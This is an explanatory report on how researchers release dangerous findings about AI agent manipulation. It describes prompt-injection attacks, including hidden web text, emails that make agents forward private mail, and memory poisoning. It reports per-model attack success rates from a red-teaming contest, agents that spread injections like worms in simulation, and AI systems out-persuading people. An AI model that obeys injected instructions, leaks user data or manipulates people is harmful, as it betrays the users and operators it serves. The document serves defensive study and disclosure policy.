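# Tiered disclosure of dangerous findings in agent manipulation research

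## What is agent manipulation research, and which findings are dangerous?

Agent manipulation research studies how outside content or people can make an AI agent act against its user or operator. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a code repository. Researchers look for weaknesses so that developers can repair them and users can work around them, but some findings would be just as useful to attackers. One way to handle such findings is tiered disclosure, in which the researcher releases different parts of a finding to different groups at different times. Software security, biology and cryptography have all had similar disputes over disclosure. For AI agents, the first thing to settle is what a finding contains, because it usually has several parts that are not equally dangerous.

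### How outsiders manipulate an agent

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to compare three campsites. The assistant opens one campsite's website, where the owner has added text, hidden from human visitors, that tells any AI assistant to end its answer by recommending marshmallows. The model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the web page as one stream of text. If it treats the hidden text as an instruction, the user gets a decent comparison of the campsites followed by an irrelevant recommendation for marshmallows.

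That example harms nobody. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an association of AI developers, describes a harmful version, in which an email from a stranger carries hidden instructions and the user's email agent gathers sensitive messages and forwards them to the attacker. The trick is the same, but this agent has permission to read and forward the user's email.

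Both cases are prompt injections, which are instructions in the content an agent reads that the agent follows as if they were legitimate. They are indirect injections, because the attacker works through a page or an email. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's or operator's instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both types from jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. Some security lists count jailbreaks as prompt injections, but the distinction is useful. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) points out that some attacks defeat a model's refusals, while others only misuse permissions the agent already has. Safeguards don't forbid writing a sentence about marshmallows or forwarding an email, so training a model to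 refuse harmful requests does little against the second kind of attack.

Attackers can also poison an agent's memory, the record it keeps between sessions, so that the marshmallow injection still affects the agent the next week, even though the campsite has cleaned up its page. If they compromise a tool, it can run malicious code and also deliver an injection, because its output goes straight into the text that the model reasons over.

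By separating commands from data, programmers largely solved the older problem of attackers inserting commands into database queries. According to McHugh, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns defenders not to expect a similar fix for language models. Current models have no built-in way to distinguish data from instructions, and the Centre describes them as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant with real authority that outsiders can trick into misusing it. Developers can train models to resist manipulation, restrict what an agent can access or do, or build a system around the model that tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden actions. These measures reduce the number of successful attacks and the damage they do, but there is rarely a date by which the flaw is gone, and much disclosure practice for ordinary software relies on having one.

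### Agents that influence each other, and agents that influence people

This report is mainly about people manipulating agents, but there are two related fields. One is the study of how agents affect other agents. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a disclosure that OpenAI made in September 2026. In simulated environments, agents copied an injection into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation and said it would train future models against the behaviour. For disclosure, this looks similar to the case of people manipulating agents, since there is a developer to tell who can act on the finding.

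Other research covers agents that manipulate people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, then had about eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed by 4.1 points. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising charity donations.

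The weakness lies in how people respond to a fast supply of information, so developers cannot patch it. The experiments do suggest one possible safeguard. When the researchers held the AI to human writing speed and message length, its lead over the coached champion debaters disappeared. But an AI that only matches those debaters is still very persuasive, the limit would slow every honest use of the model too, and anyone running their own copy could remove it. Telling developers first, under an embargo, would therefore have done little to help them fix the problem, and it would have delayed the warning to the people who most need it, those who might be persuaded, because only publication reaches them.

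### The layers of a finding

When a developer can act on a finding, the researcher has to decide how much of it to share and with whom. Splitting the finding into five layers helps with that decision.

| Layer | What an attacker gets | What a defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness exists | A reason to look, and some idea where | Grounds to cut an agent's permissions or postpone a launch |
| Why it works | A principle that a capable person can turn into an attack | A way to spot rewordings and to design a general defence |
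| A working payload: the exact text or file that carries out the attack | An attack that takes no skill, until the target changes | Proof that the report is true, and a test for any repair |
| A tool that generates payloads | New attacks, including on targets its makers never tried | New tests and training material for every model |
| A dataset of successful attacks | A choice of attacks, and material for building a generator | Training data, and a yardstick for comparing models |

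The danger rises roughly, though not evenly, down the table. Attackers learn almost nothing from hearing that prompt injection exists, since researchers identified it in 2022, but they learn more from hearing that a specific product has a specific vulnerability. Defenders can do a surprising amount with the top layer alone. For example, after OpenAI's news about self-copying injections, outside commentators whom Cross cites advised companies to limit which agents have tools that can write, which companies can do without seeing the payload.

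Getting from the second layer to the third takes less work than in most of computer security. Turning the description of a software flaw into a working attack can take weeks of expert labour, whereas an injection is often a few sentences of ordinary language. McHugh stresses that many different wordings lead a model to the same action. Someone who understands why one of them works can therefore write another, and a defender who has only the first string can't block the new one. The explanation is the difficult layer to handle, because defenders need it more than they need the payload, but publishing it gives attackers much of what withholding the payload was supposed to keep from them.

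Unlike a payload, a generator remains useful when the target changes. GPT-Red, the subject of Wallace and colleagues' paper, is an internal OpenAI model trained to find injections. OpenAI reports that it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for the human contestants. It was also given a description of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and a simulation to practise on, and it then got the real machine to cut a price, order a new item to sell at a loss and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 but kept GPT-Red private. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), dated two months after OpenAI's paper, notes that OpenAI has not released the details of the training recipe either. It presents its own method for training an attacker against frontier models, so OpenAI's secrecy did not stop others from working on generators.

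Datasets seem to be the most valuable layer for defence, but adding more attacks to them does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large dataset may consist of one attack repeated with small changes. Wallace and colleagues describe a related problem in which models overfit to the attack patterns in a limited dataset and remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. The number of attacks in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to its value for defence, and their variety matters more.

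### Terms for release decisions

Full disclosure means publishing every detail of a finding to everyone at once. Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developer first, usually through its own reporting channel, and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. An embargo is a fixed period in which those who know of a finding agree not to publish it. Partial disclosure means publishing that a finding exists and what it implies, but withholding the details needed to reproduce it.

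Coordinated disclosure controls when people learn of a finding, and partial disclosure controls what they learn. Tiered disclosure controls both, separately for each class of recipient. A researcher might publish the first two layers, send the payload to the developer and give the dataset to a government institute. Researchers can also use the schemes in sequence, for example by publishing only part of a finding when an embargo ends.

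### A competition and its split release

Gray Swan, an AI security startup in Pittsburgh, made a choice of this kind after a public contest in late 2025, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers: 18 for agents that use tools such as shopping or email services, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario let the participant plant text in one place, such as the body of an email. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. Software checked the action and a language model graded the reply. Participants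 did not know which of the 13 models they were attacking.

Excluding duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3.2%, succeeded. Every model was successfully attacked at least once. The success rate was highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. It was 4.8% against Moonshot's Kimi K2 and, among Anthropic's models, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. In the main rounds, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. Attacks on tool-using agents succeeded most often, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

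These figures overstate the danger in some ways. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which few real attackers do, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off the filters normally used with a model. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) argues that even 0.5% is serious when an agent handles thousands of outside inputs a day. This is partly right, but the 0.5% is a share of deliberate attacks, and most of those inputs are not attacks. A better reason for worry is that participants kept succeeding at a steady rate and went on finding ways to make every model fail for as long as they tried.

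Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models, which produced the most useful result for disclosure. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba that anyone can download, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5. One template from a single participant worked with minimal changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Two payloads in the same layer can therefore differ enormously in the harm they would do if misused.

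The organisers built their release around that difference:

- The public received the scenarios and the judging software, plus 95 successful attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. The paper also lists 27 attack strategies with simplified examples, but it describes the templates that worked most widely only in outline, to prevent misuse.
- Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones.
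- The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received everything.
- Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to evaluate a model on the full benchmark, which gives them a score without giving them the attacks.

Dziemian writes that, besides limiting misuse, the held-out portion "preserves benchmark integrity", since developers could train on a published test and make its scores worthless. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the American institute wants the data to improve its own security measurements and to advise on the design of later contests.

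Publishing the 95 attacks in the public tier could put people who run Qwen at risk, because the attacks worked on it. Users of other open models may also be at risk, since attacks that worked on Qwen succeeded 25% to 64% of the time when replayed on the weaker models. Nobody can recall a downloaded model to repair it. Dziemian calls the 95 attacks safe to publish because they do not compromise proprietary systems. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as collaborators on the scenarios, but not Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

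Withheld attacks can stop working on newer models while the general weakness remains. By July 2026, Wallace and colleagues had rerun the contest's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6 without a single real success, but new attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same scenarios still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. The old attacks may still work against older or weaker models that remain in use.

Gray Swan has kept collecting attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists further contest rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October the company opened a successor contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anyone may enter Gray Swan's public arena, where the models have their guardrails on. Its private arenas for AI developers, which sometimes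 use models without guardrails, are open only to vetted participants who have signed nondisclosure agreements.

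## What does a tiered disclosure regime consist of?

Gray Swan had to decide which attacks to withhold and who could still have access to them. A tiered regime also needs rules for when material passes to a wider group, who can order or block that release, and what everyone does if the material leaks. Researchers tend to plan the initial restrictions carefully and cover these later rules in a sentence or two, but a badly chosen condition for wider release can undo sensible restrictions.

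### What to withhold, and from whom

MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, tested how well eight open-weight models resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) contains the taxonomy of attacks, the scoring rubric and the error rates of the automated judge, but MLCommons withheld the prompts, templates and code. It also withheld the names of the attacks, although all of them came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions. A determined attacker could probably find most of them, but a list of those that experts thought worth testing would shorten the search. Developers could also use the list to train their models to resist only those attacks.

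The paper also withholds some results. It gives each model an overall grade and shows how the models did as a group on each kind of harm, but not how a particular model did on a particular harm. An attacker could use a table of those results to pick the weakest target, even though the table would contain no attack. A release plan therefore has to cover measurements as well as the five layers of a finding.

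The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors handle reports of software flaws, suggests sorting recipients by what they would do with the information. In its *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, whoever writes the patch hears first, because everyone else is waiting for it, and companies that only install the patch can hear later. For a finding about agents, that would usually mean telling the model's developer first, then the companies that build products on the model, then their customers.

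Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of n recipients leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. CERT/CC calculates that if p is one in a thousand, the chance is about 1% for ten recipients, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. In the 2021 case of Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors. With the same p, the chance of a leak was about 81%. The real risk in large cases is probably higher than the formula gives, since each vendor involves several people and a bigger group includes more who have never handled an embargo. A long embargo adds to the risk even when few people know about the finding.

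A trusted tier can restrict how people use material as well as who gets it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that the Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the pilot. The information they share must concern vulnerabilities, threats to models, or capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use it only for nine listed purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards.

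Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that member firms have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete security improvements but does not describe them. Terms are easier to enforce among six known members than among a thousand strangers, but the arrangement excludes Alibaba and Moonshot, whose models Gray Swan's contestants also successfully attacked. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

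### When material moves to a wider tier

A calendar date is the simplest trigger. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), a study of systems through which AI agents buy and sell, first appeared as a preprint without the code locations or working exploits. Full release was set for 4 October 2026, 90 days after Coral OS, Fetch.ai and Google were notified on 6 July. Google's reward programme declined the reports, and the other two companies had not yet responded when the preprint appeared, but the date did not change. The main advantage of a fixed date is that a vendor cannot delay publication by failing to respond.

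A publication date is set without knowing when the danger will pass, so some researchers wait for an event instead, usually the release of a patch. Maple and colleagues will publish results for each model on each kind of harm only when they can attach margins of error, a condition that a member organisation suggested. They cannot meet it yet because their automated judge makes too many mistakes and they have only 24 starting prompts for each harm.

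During the consultations, child-safety experts also advised that model-by-model results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it, so MLCommons expects to release those results in future. For weapons capable of mass harm, it expects never to release anything more detailed than results pooled across all models.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of people who handle security emergencies, recommends considering an early public notice before the main release, as a middle way between secrecy and full disclosure. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) allows such a notice to name the product, the worst that could happen and where the advisory will appear, with no hint of how to exploit the flaw. In April 2016, for instance, the developers of the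 encryption software OpenSSL announced that fixes for several serious flaws would arrive in five days. This let system administrators set aside time for the update while revealing little to attackers. An agent's developer could similarly tell customers which product to be ready to restrict and when.

### Who decides, and what happens after a leak

Sometimes one person makes all the disclosure decisions. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' safeguards weaken over long conversations, the author decided what to withhold and not to notify any vendor, and personally handles requests for the withheld material. This arrangement is quick, but nobody else is in a position to object.

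At the other extreme, the affected developer has a veto. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators who work within an AI company, considers an exit clause that would let the company block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn the assessment's purpose and dates. Companies may be more willing to admit evaluators on those terms. But they could also withhold embarrassing results along with dangerous ones, and outsiders could not tell why the findings were withheld.

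MLCommons takes an intermediate approach. It circulated preliminary results and its disclosure plan to its working group and outside experts before publishing. Under its policy, the provider of an open-weight model could refuse publication only if the model's licence prohibited benchmarking, and none did. It also keeps the withheld evidence for authorised auditors, which matters because readers of a tiered release cannot check the most important parts themselves. But so far, the only review of the attack code that Maple and colleagues mention came from a member organisation, so the reviewer was not fully independent.

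FIRST recommends logging who has had access to the material, so that a leak can be traced to its source. After a leak, the vendor should find out how far the material has spread, prioritize the repair and tell users about any stopgap, even one that makes the product work less well. A sharing group can expel the member responsible, which may deter the next leak but does nothing about the current one. By then, continued secrecy mostly keeps information from defenders. When tracking who knows what has become so complicated that a leak is practically certain, CERT/CC says "you might as well go public". It would therefore be sensible to decide beforehand which protective information to give everyone as soon as somebody confirms a leak.

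### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum has worked out a scheme for a neighbouring problem, namely how to report tests of whether AI models could help someone create a biological threat. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the contents of such a test like this:

| Tier | Who receives it | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
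| Public | Everyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, harmless example tasks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and go-betweens | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and how testers boosted the model's abilities |
| Private | Those responsible for the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

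Material moves to a wider audience only when there is "high confidence" that this will not create an information hazard, where the details help someone do harm, or an attention hazard, where publicity gives someone the idea. The rule matters most when experts disagree, because disagreement keeps material restricted. Many of those the Forum consulted wanted testers to publish how they had boosted a model's abilities, since nobody can interpret a score without knowing that. There was no consensus, so the information went into the middle tier.

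The argument for this is that a researcher can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one. Maple and colleagues likewise treated each disclosure decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. With biological weapons, the worst case is a catastrophe, and relatively few people need the details to prevent it. A hijacked shopping agent does much less harm, and everyone who runs a shopping agent has to take some defensive measures. Copying the Forum's default into agent research would therefore bring most of its drawbacks with only part of its justification.

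The Forum also lets the result of a test change the tier. For example, a report should normally name the models it covers, but not if one of them turns out to have a weakness that would significantly increase the biological risk. If the model is already publicly available, the Forum leans towards naming it so that outside experts can help. This is reasonable in any single case, but over many reports readers will learn to take a missing name as bad news, and the public will see reassuring results in more detail than alarming ones. Some experts want more openness for reassuring results, arguing that a claim that a model *can't* do something needs outside checking and gives attackers little help. That seems right, but it would widen the imbalance. The Forum also suggests that researchers still publish an overall risk level when a model crosses a danger threshold, which would reduce the imbalance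 somewhat.

### The release plan for *Voluntary Servitude*

In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) report an attack on deployed agents and describe a staged release in their ethics statement. Before releasing any materials, they notified the providers of every model they had tested, the vendors of four browser agents and the makers of two products that detect attacks. Each notice included a defence and started a 90-day embargo, with an extension where a fix is under way.

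The paper gives everyone the measurements, a description of the payloads detailed enough to interpret them, and one example of each type. It also includes the full defence and the prompt for the model that graded the answers. Researchers can request the testing software now. The complete templates, payloads and text collections will be available only after the embargo, on request and under research-use terms. The web page used for the browser test lists invented businesses, and the team keeps it offline.

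Publishing the defence immediately is the best part of the plan. The defence is an instruction that agent developers can add themselves, without a vendor's patch or anyone's permission. Attackers can also read it and look for a way around it, but they could do that with any widely used defence.

The later stages are less settled. Requests for materials and reports of misuse both go to one author's email address, and the statement gives no criteria for approving a request. Research-use terms will restrain only people who keep to them. Timing the release is also difficult because there is only one set of payloads, while each vendor has its own embargo, which may be extended. Releasing the payloads when the first embargo ends would expose customers of the slower vendors, but waiting for the last embargo would let the slowest vendor set the release date.

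### Hard cases

A paper can fit the definition of tiered disclosure by withholding its payloads, yet explain the method so well that a reader could rebuild them in an afternoon. Maple and colleagues offer a more useful test, based on whether the published part merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. A paper that fails this test has more or less published its payloads, because withholding them barely delays an attacker.

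*ADVERSA* is a borderline case. It names the general strategies that worked, because the literature already covers them, but withholds the exact wording, because that could help attackers. It also gives the strategies' familiarity as the reason for not notifying vendors. That reason is hard to reconcile with withholding the wording, since wording that could help attackers would presumably also have been useful to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models the author tested.

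Putting a dataset behind a request form is still full disclosure if the owner approves everyone, because the only class of recipient is people who can fill in a form. The form lets the owner contact every recipient if something goes wrong, and it keeps out the automated crawlers that collect training data, which helps keep benchmark results valid. But it won't keep out an attacker. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that the owner would accept anyone, because unsuitable people may not bother to apply. A better test is to ask what would get an applicant refused, and this applies equally to managed access to protein-design data.

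An embargo needs an end date, but researchers can end up without one. For example, they may promise to publish once the developer has fixed the flaw, and the flaw may turn out to be a form of prompt injection that training reduces but never removes. The Frontier Model Forum avoids this by allowing vulnerabilities to be shared more widely after a patch or a preset time, such as 12 months. Zendel and colleagues state no limit on extensions, so their plan could delay publication indefinitely. Permanent withholding can be legitimate, as with MLCommons's weapons results, but researchers should then say that it is permanent and justify that choice.

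### Access to findings and access to models

AI companies use much the same vocabulary of tiers, vetting and trusted access to describe who can use their models, rather than who can see dangerous findings. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. By default, Anthropic keeps data from these organisations' use of Mythos for 30 days for safety monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme with more tiers, in which higher levels of verification unlock more powerful capabilities, up to a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

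These schemes restrict access to a capability that the company still holds, so it can monitor customers and cut them off. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. No government could suspend access to a payload that forty laboratories had already received by email. Whoever vets the recipients of a finding therefore has to choose correctly the first time, whereas a company that misjudges a customer can close the account, although it can't undo what the customer has already done.

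The distinction between models and findings is not always clear. A model with downloadable weights is as hard to recall as a published finding, while Gray Swan's score-only evaluations turn a finding into a service. An attack generator such as GPT-Red is both a model and a layer of a finding. OpenAI could let an outside team run it against the team's own agents, and could log every session and withdraw access at any time, but the team would still have the attacks it had already generated.

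## When should withholding part of a finding reduce harm?

Even a carefully designed release plan can do more harm than good. If attackers would find the withheld payload within a week anyway, withholding it mostly keeps it from defenders. People were arguing about when secrecy improves security before AI agents existed, and they disagree mainly about what attackers already know and whether defenders can use what they learn.

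### How true information can do harm

The Frontier Model Forum's rule for releasing test results mentions information hazards and attention hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as any risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it, and counts attention hazards as one kind. Another kind is the data hazard, which comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, because a suitably prepared person can work out the details.

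A payload is a data hazard, and the explanation of why it works is an idea hazard. Announcing that a particular shopping agent is easy to hijack creates an attention hazard, even if every technique has already been published. Withholding the payload reduces only the data hazard.

The case for secrecy assumes that attackers lack the information and that withholding it will keep it from them. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at secrecy may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A paper that advertises its strongest attack on a named product but withholds the attack itself runs a similar risk.

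This theory is of limited use for release decisions because it lists harms without weighing them. Almost every security finding is an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, so classifying a finding as one doesn't determine whether to publish it. Bostrom accepts this, and thinks the best response to a hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of information are so large. He also notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. A developer's veto over embarrassing findings might do the same.

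### Secrets that wear out

In his 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, law professor Peter Swire wanted to know why soldiers value secrecy while many programmers insist that "there is no security through obscurity". He uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first intruder, but anyone who saw it happen will walk around it, and it stops working once intruders tell each other about it. Secrecy therefore works best when attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each one, and they don't share what they learn.

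Mass-market software meets none of those conditions. A hacker can get hold of many copies, try one route after another and post the one that works. Swire compares this to video games, where one player finds the way past a difficult level and soon everyone knows it.

Swire later turned the idea into a matrix, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. It has four cases:

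| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure helps attackers little | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing changes little |
| Disclosure helps attackers a lot | Information sharing: weigh the two effects | Military: keep it secret |

The open-source case assumes that disclosure tells attackers little they don't already know, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to other people. The first assumption is often plausible for AI agents. Attackers can easily send an agent thousands of injections, watch what it does and share results online, so a weakness probably won't stay secret for long.

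The assumption about better defences is weaker. Swire points out that if defenders have patched everything they can and a flaw remains, openness helps more attackers exploit it without improving defences. Prompt injection is partly like this, although operators can still cut an agent's permissions. Many serious findings about agents would therefore help both attackers and defenders substantially. They fall into the information-sharing case, where tiered disclosure looks most attractive but the matrix gives the least guidance, because the answer depends on whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more.

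Swire posted the paper to the Full Disclosure mailing list, where security researchers criticized it sharply. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected that researchers normally look for flaws by testing their own copy of a system rather than attacking a live one. They control that copy completely and can reset it as often as they like. He allowed few exceptions, such as web applications, which run on someone else's machines.

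This objection applies well to AI. An attacker can practise on an open-weight model at home, unobserved. A closed model is more like a web application, because the provider can log suspicious attempts and close the attacker's account. Secrets about closed models should therefore last longer, unless attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. In Gray Swan's contest, how well attacks transferred depended heavily on the target.

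Shostack argued in *Swire on Disclosure* that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions. He also suggested that attackers need only enough information to get started. Swire replied that, to the extent that this is true, there is less reason to withhold. Attackers probably need less information to get started with injections than with most software exploits, because injections are easier to write.

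### Whether defenders can use the information

A disclosure that gives attackers new information may still be worthwhile if it helps defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed their optimism about disclosure from computer security, where conditions are unusually favorable to defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

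Locks are a less favorable case. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive the master key for a whole building from one ordinary key. He found no simple and fully effective remedy except to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI misuse will often be more like the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Detection may not help much, since attackers can train their systems to evade it. When the team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news, filtered its output through a detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will worsen misuse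 in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

This applies better to AI that persuades people than to people who hijack agents. A developer can retrain a model centrally, and an operator can remove a permission in an afternoon, so an agent's vulnerability to hijacking is somewhere between a software bug and a master-key lock in how easily it can be fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe also expect that defenders will often be large technology companies, which could discover the relevant insight themselves. This holds for the companies that train the models, but many businesses that run agents on those models have no researchers who could do so.

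Critics of partial release argue that others will reproduce whatever a researcher withholds. After OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own to show that withholding was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe seem right to answer that even if some people can reproduce the work, most wrongdoers may not be able to.

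They also say that researchers should disregard the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question suits a conference or a funder, which can set a norm. It is less helpful to a researcher whose rivals are about to publish anyway, because withholding would delay defenders and stop hardly any attackers.

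Who benefits also depends on which part of a finding is published. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A strong scientific insight helps experts who could not quite have reached it themselves, while finished code helps people who could not have written it. Withholding a payload therefore mainly stops people who could copy one but not write their own.

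### A simple model of withholding

Suppose a researcher publishes a description of a weakness, gives the payload to n recipients and withholds it from everyone else for T days. The probability S that it stays secret for the whole period is roughly:

S = e^(−λT) × (1 − p)ⁿ × (1 − r)

Here λ is the daily rate of rediscovery, p is the chance that any one recipient leaks the payload, and r is the chance that attackers rebuild it from the published description. Withholding pays if:

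S × A > D

A is the harm avoided if the secret holds, and D is the harm that results from leaving defenders uninformed.

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates. All three cases assume 40 recipients, a 1% chance that each one leaks and a 20% chance that attackers rebuild the payload.

| Case | No rediscovery | No leak | No rebuilding | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, λ = 0.002 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
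| 90 days, λ = 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 30 days, λ = 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

When rediscovery is slow, withholding part of a finding should reduce harm if A is more than about 2.2 times D. When rediscovery is ten times faster, A has to be more than 11 times D. Cutting the embargo to 30 days lowers the required ratio to 3.4, which looks like an easy improvement.

But a higher S over a shorter T protects people for less time. If the developer needs 60 days to retrain the model, a payload that stays secret for 30 days and then becomes public leaves users exposed for the next 30. S also leaves out the protection from a secret that lasts 80 days out of 90. Counting protected days avoids that problem. With λ at 0.02, and assuming that any leak or rebuilding happens at the start, the 90-day embargo gives 22 protected days on average and the 30-day embargo gives 12. The longer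 embargo therefore adds about ten days of protection, but defenders go without the payload for an extra 60 days.

Multiplying the three factors assumes they are independent, which they aren't. Publishing an explanation, or just naming a product, encourages people to search there, so it can raise λ as well as r. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, describe two researchers whose published work suggested that Microsoft's malware scanner had more flaws to find. Anyone who followed their lead and found another flaw there was not working independently.

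Leaks can also have a common cause. If all 40 recipients download the payload from the same portal, one break-in exposes it however careful they are. In other ways the formula is too pessimistic. The attackers who could rediscover a payload are often the ones who could rebuild it, so multiplying the two risks partly counts them twice. The formula also uses the same p for short and long embargoes. If recipients had a third of the time in which to leak, and p fell in proportion to a third of its value, S in the 30-day case would be about 0.38.

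The model also simplifies by treating the payload as either secret or not. An intelligence service finding the payload and telling nobody counts as the same failure as someone posting it on a public forum, though the post would expose it to far more people. The model is more useful for identifying which factor matters most than for deciding whether to publish a particular payload.

### How quickly do others find the same flaw?

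For ordinary software, there is some evidence about λ. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) analysed data and concluded, as Herr and colleagues summarise it, that finding and patching flaws had little long-term benefit. Rediscovery is central to this dispute. If nobody else would have found a flaw, publishing it gives attackers something new to use against everyone who is slow to install the patch, but if attackers are about to find it anyway, a patch is urgent.

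Herr and colleagues looked for cases in which different people reported the same flaw. They collected 2,679 records, nearly all for serious flaws, and found duplicates for 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was only 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, but that figure came from two duplicates among 57 records. OpenSSL's records also list only one discoverer of Heartbleed, a flaw that two teams found within days of each other.

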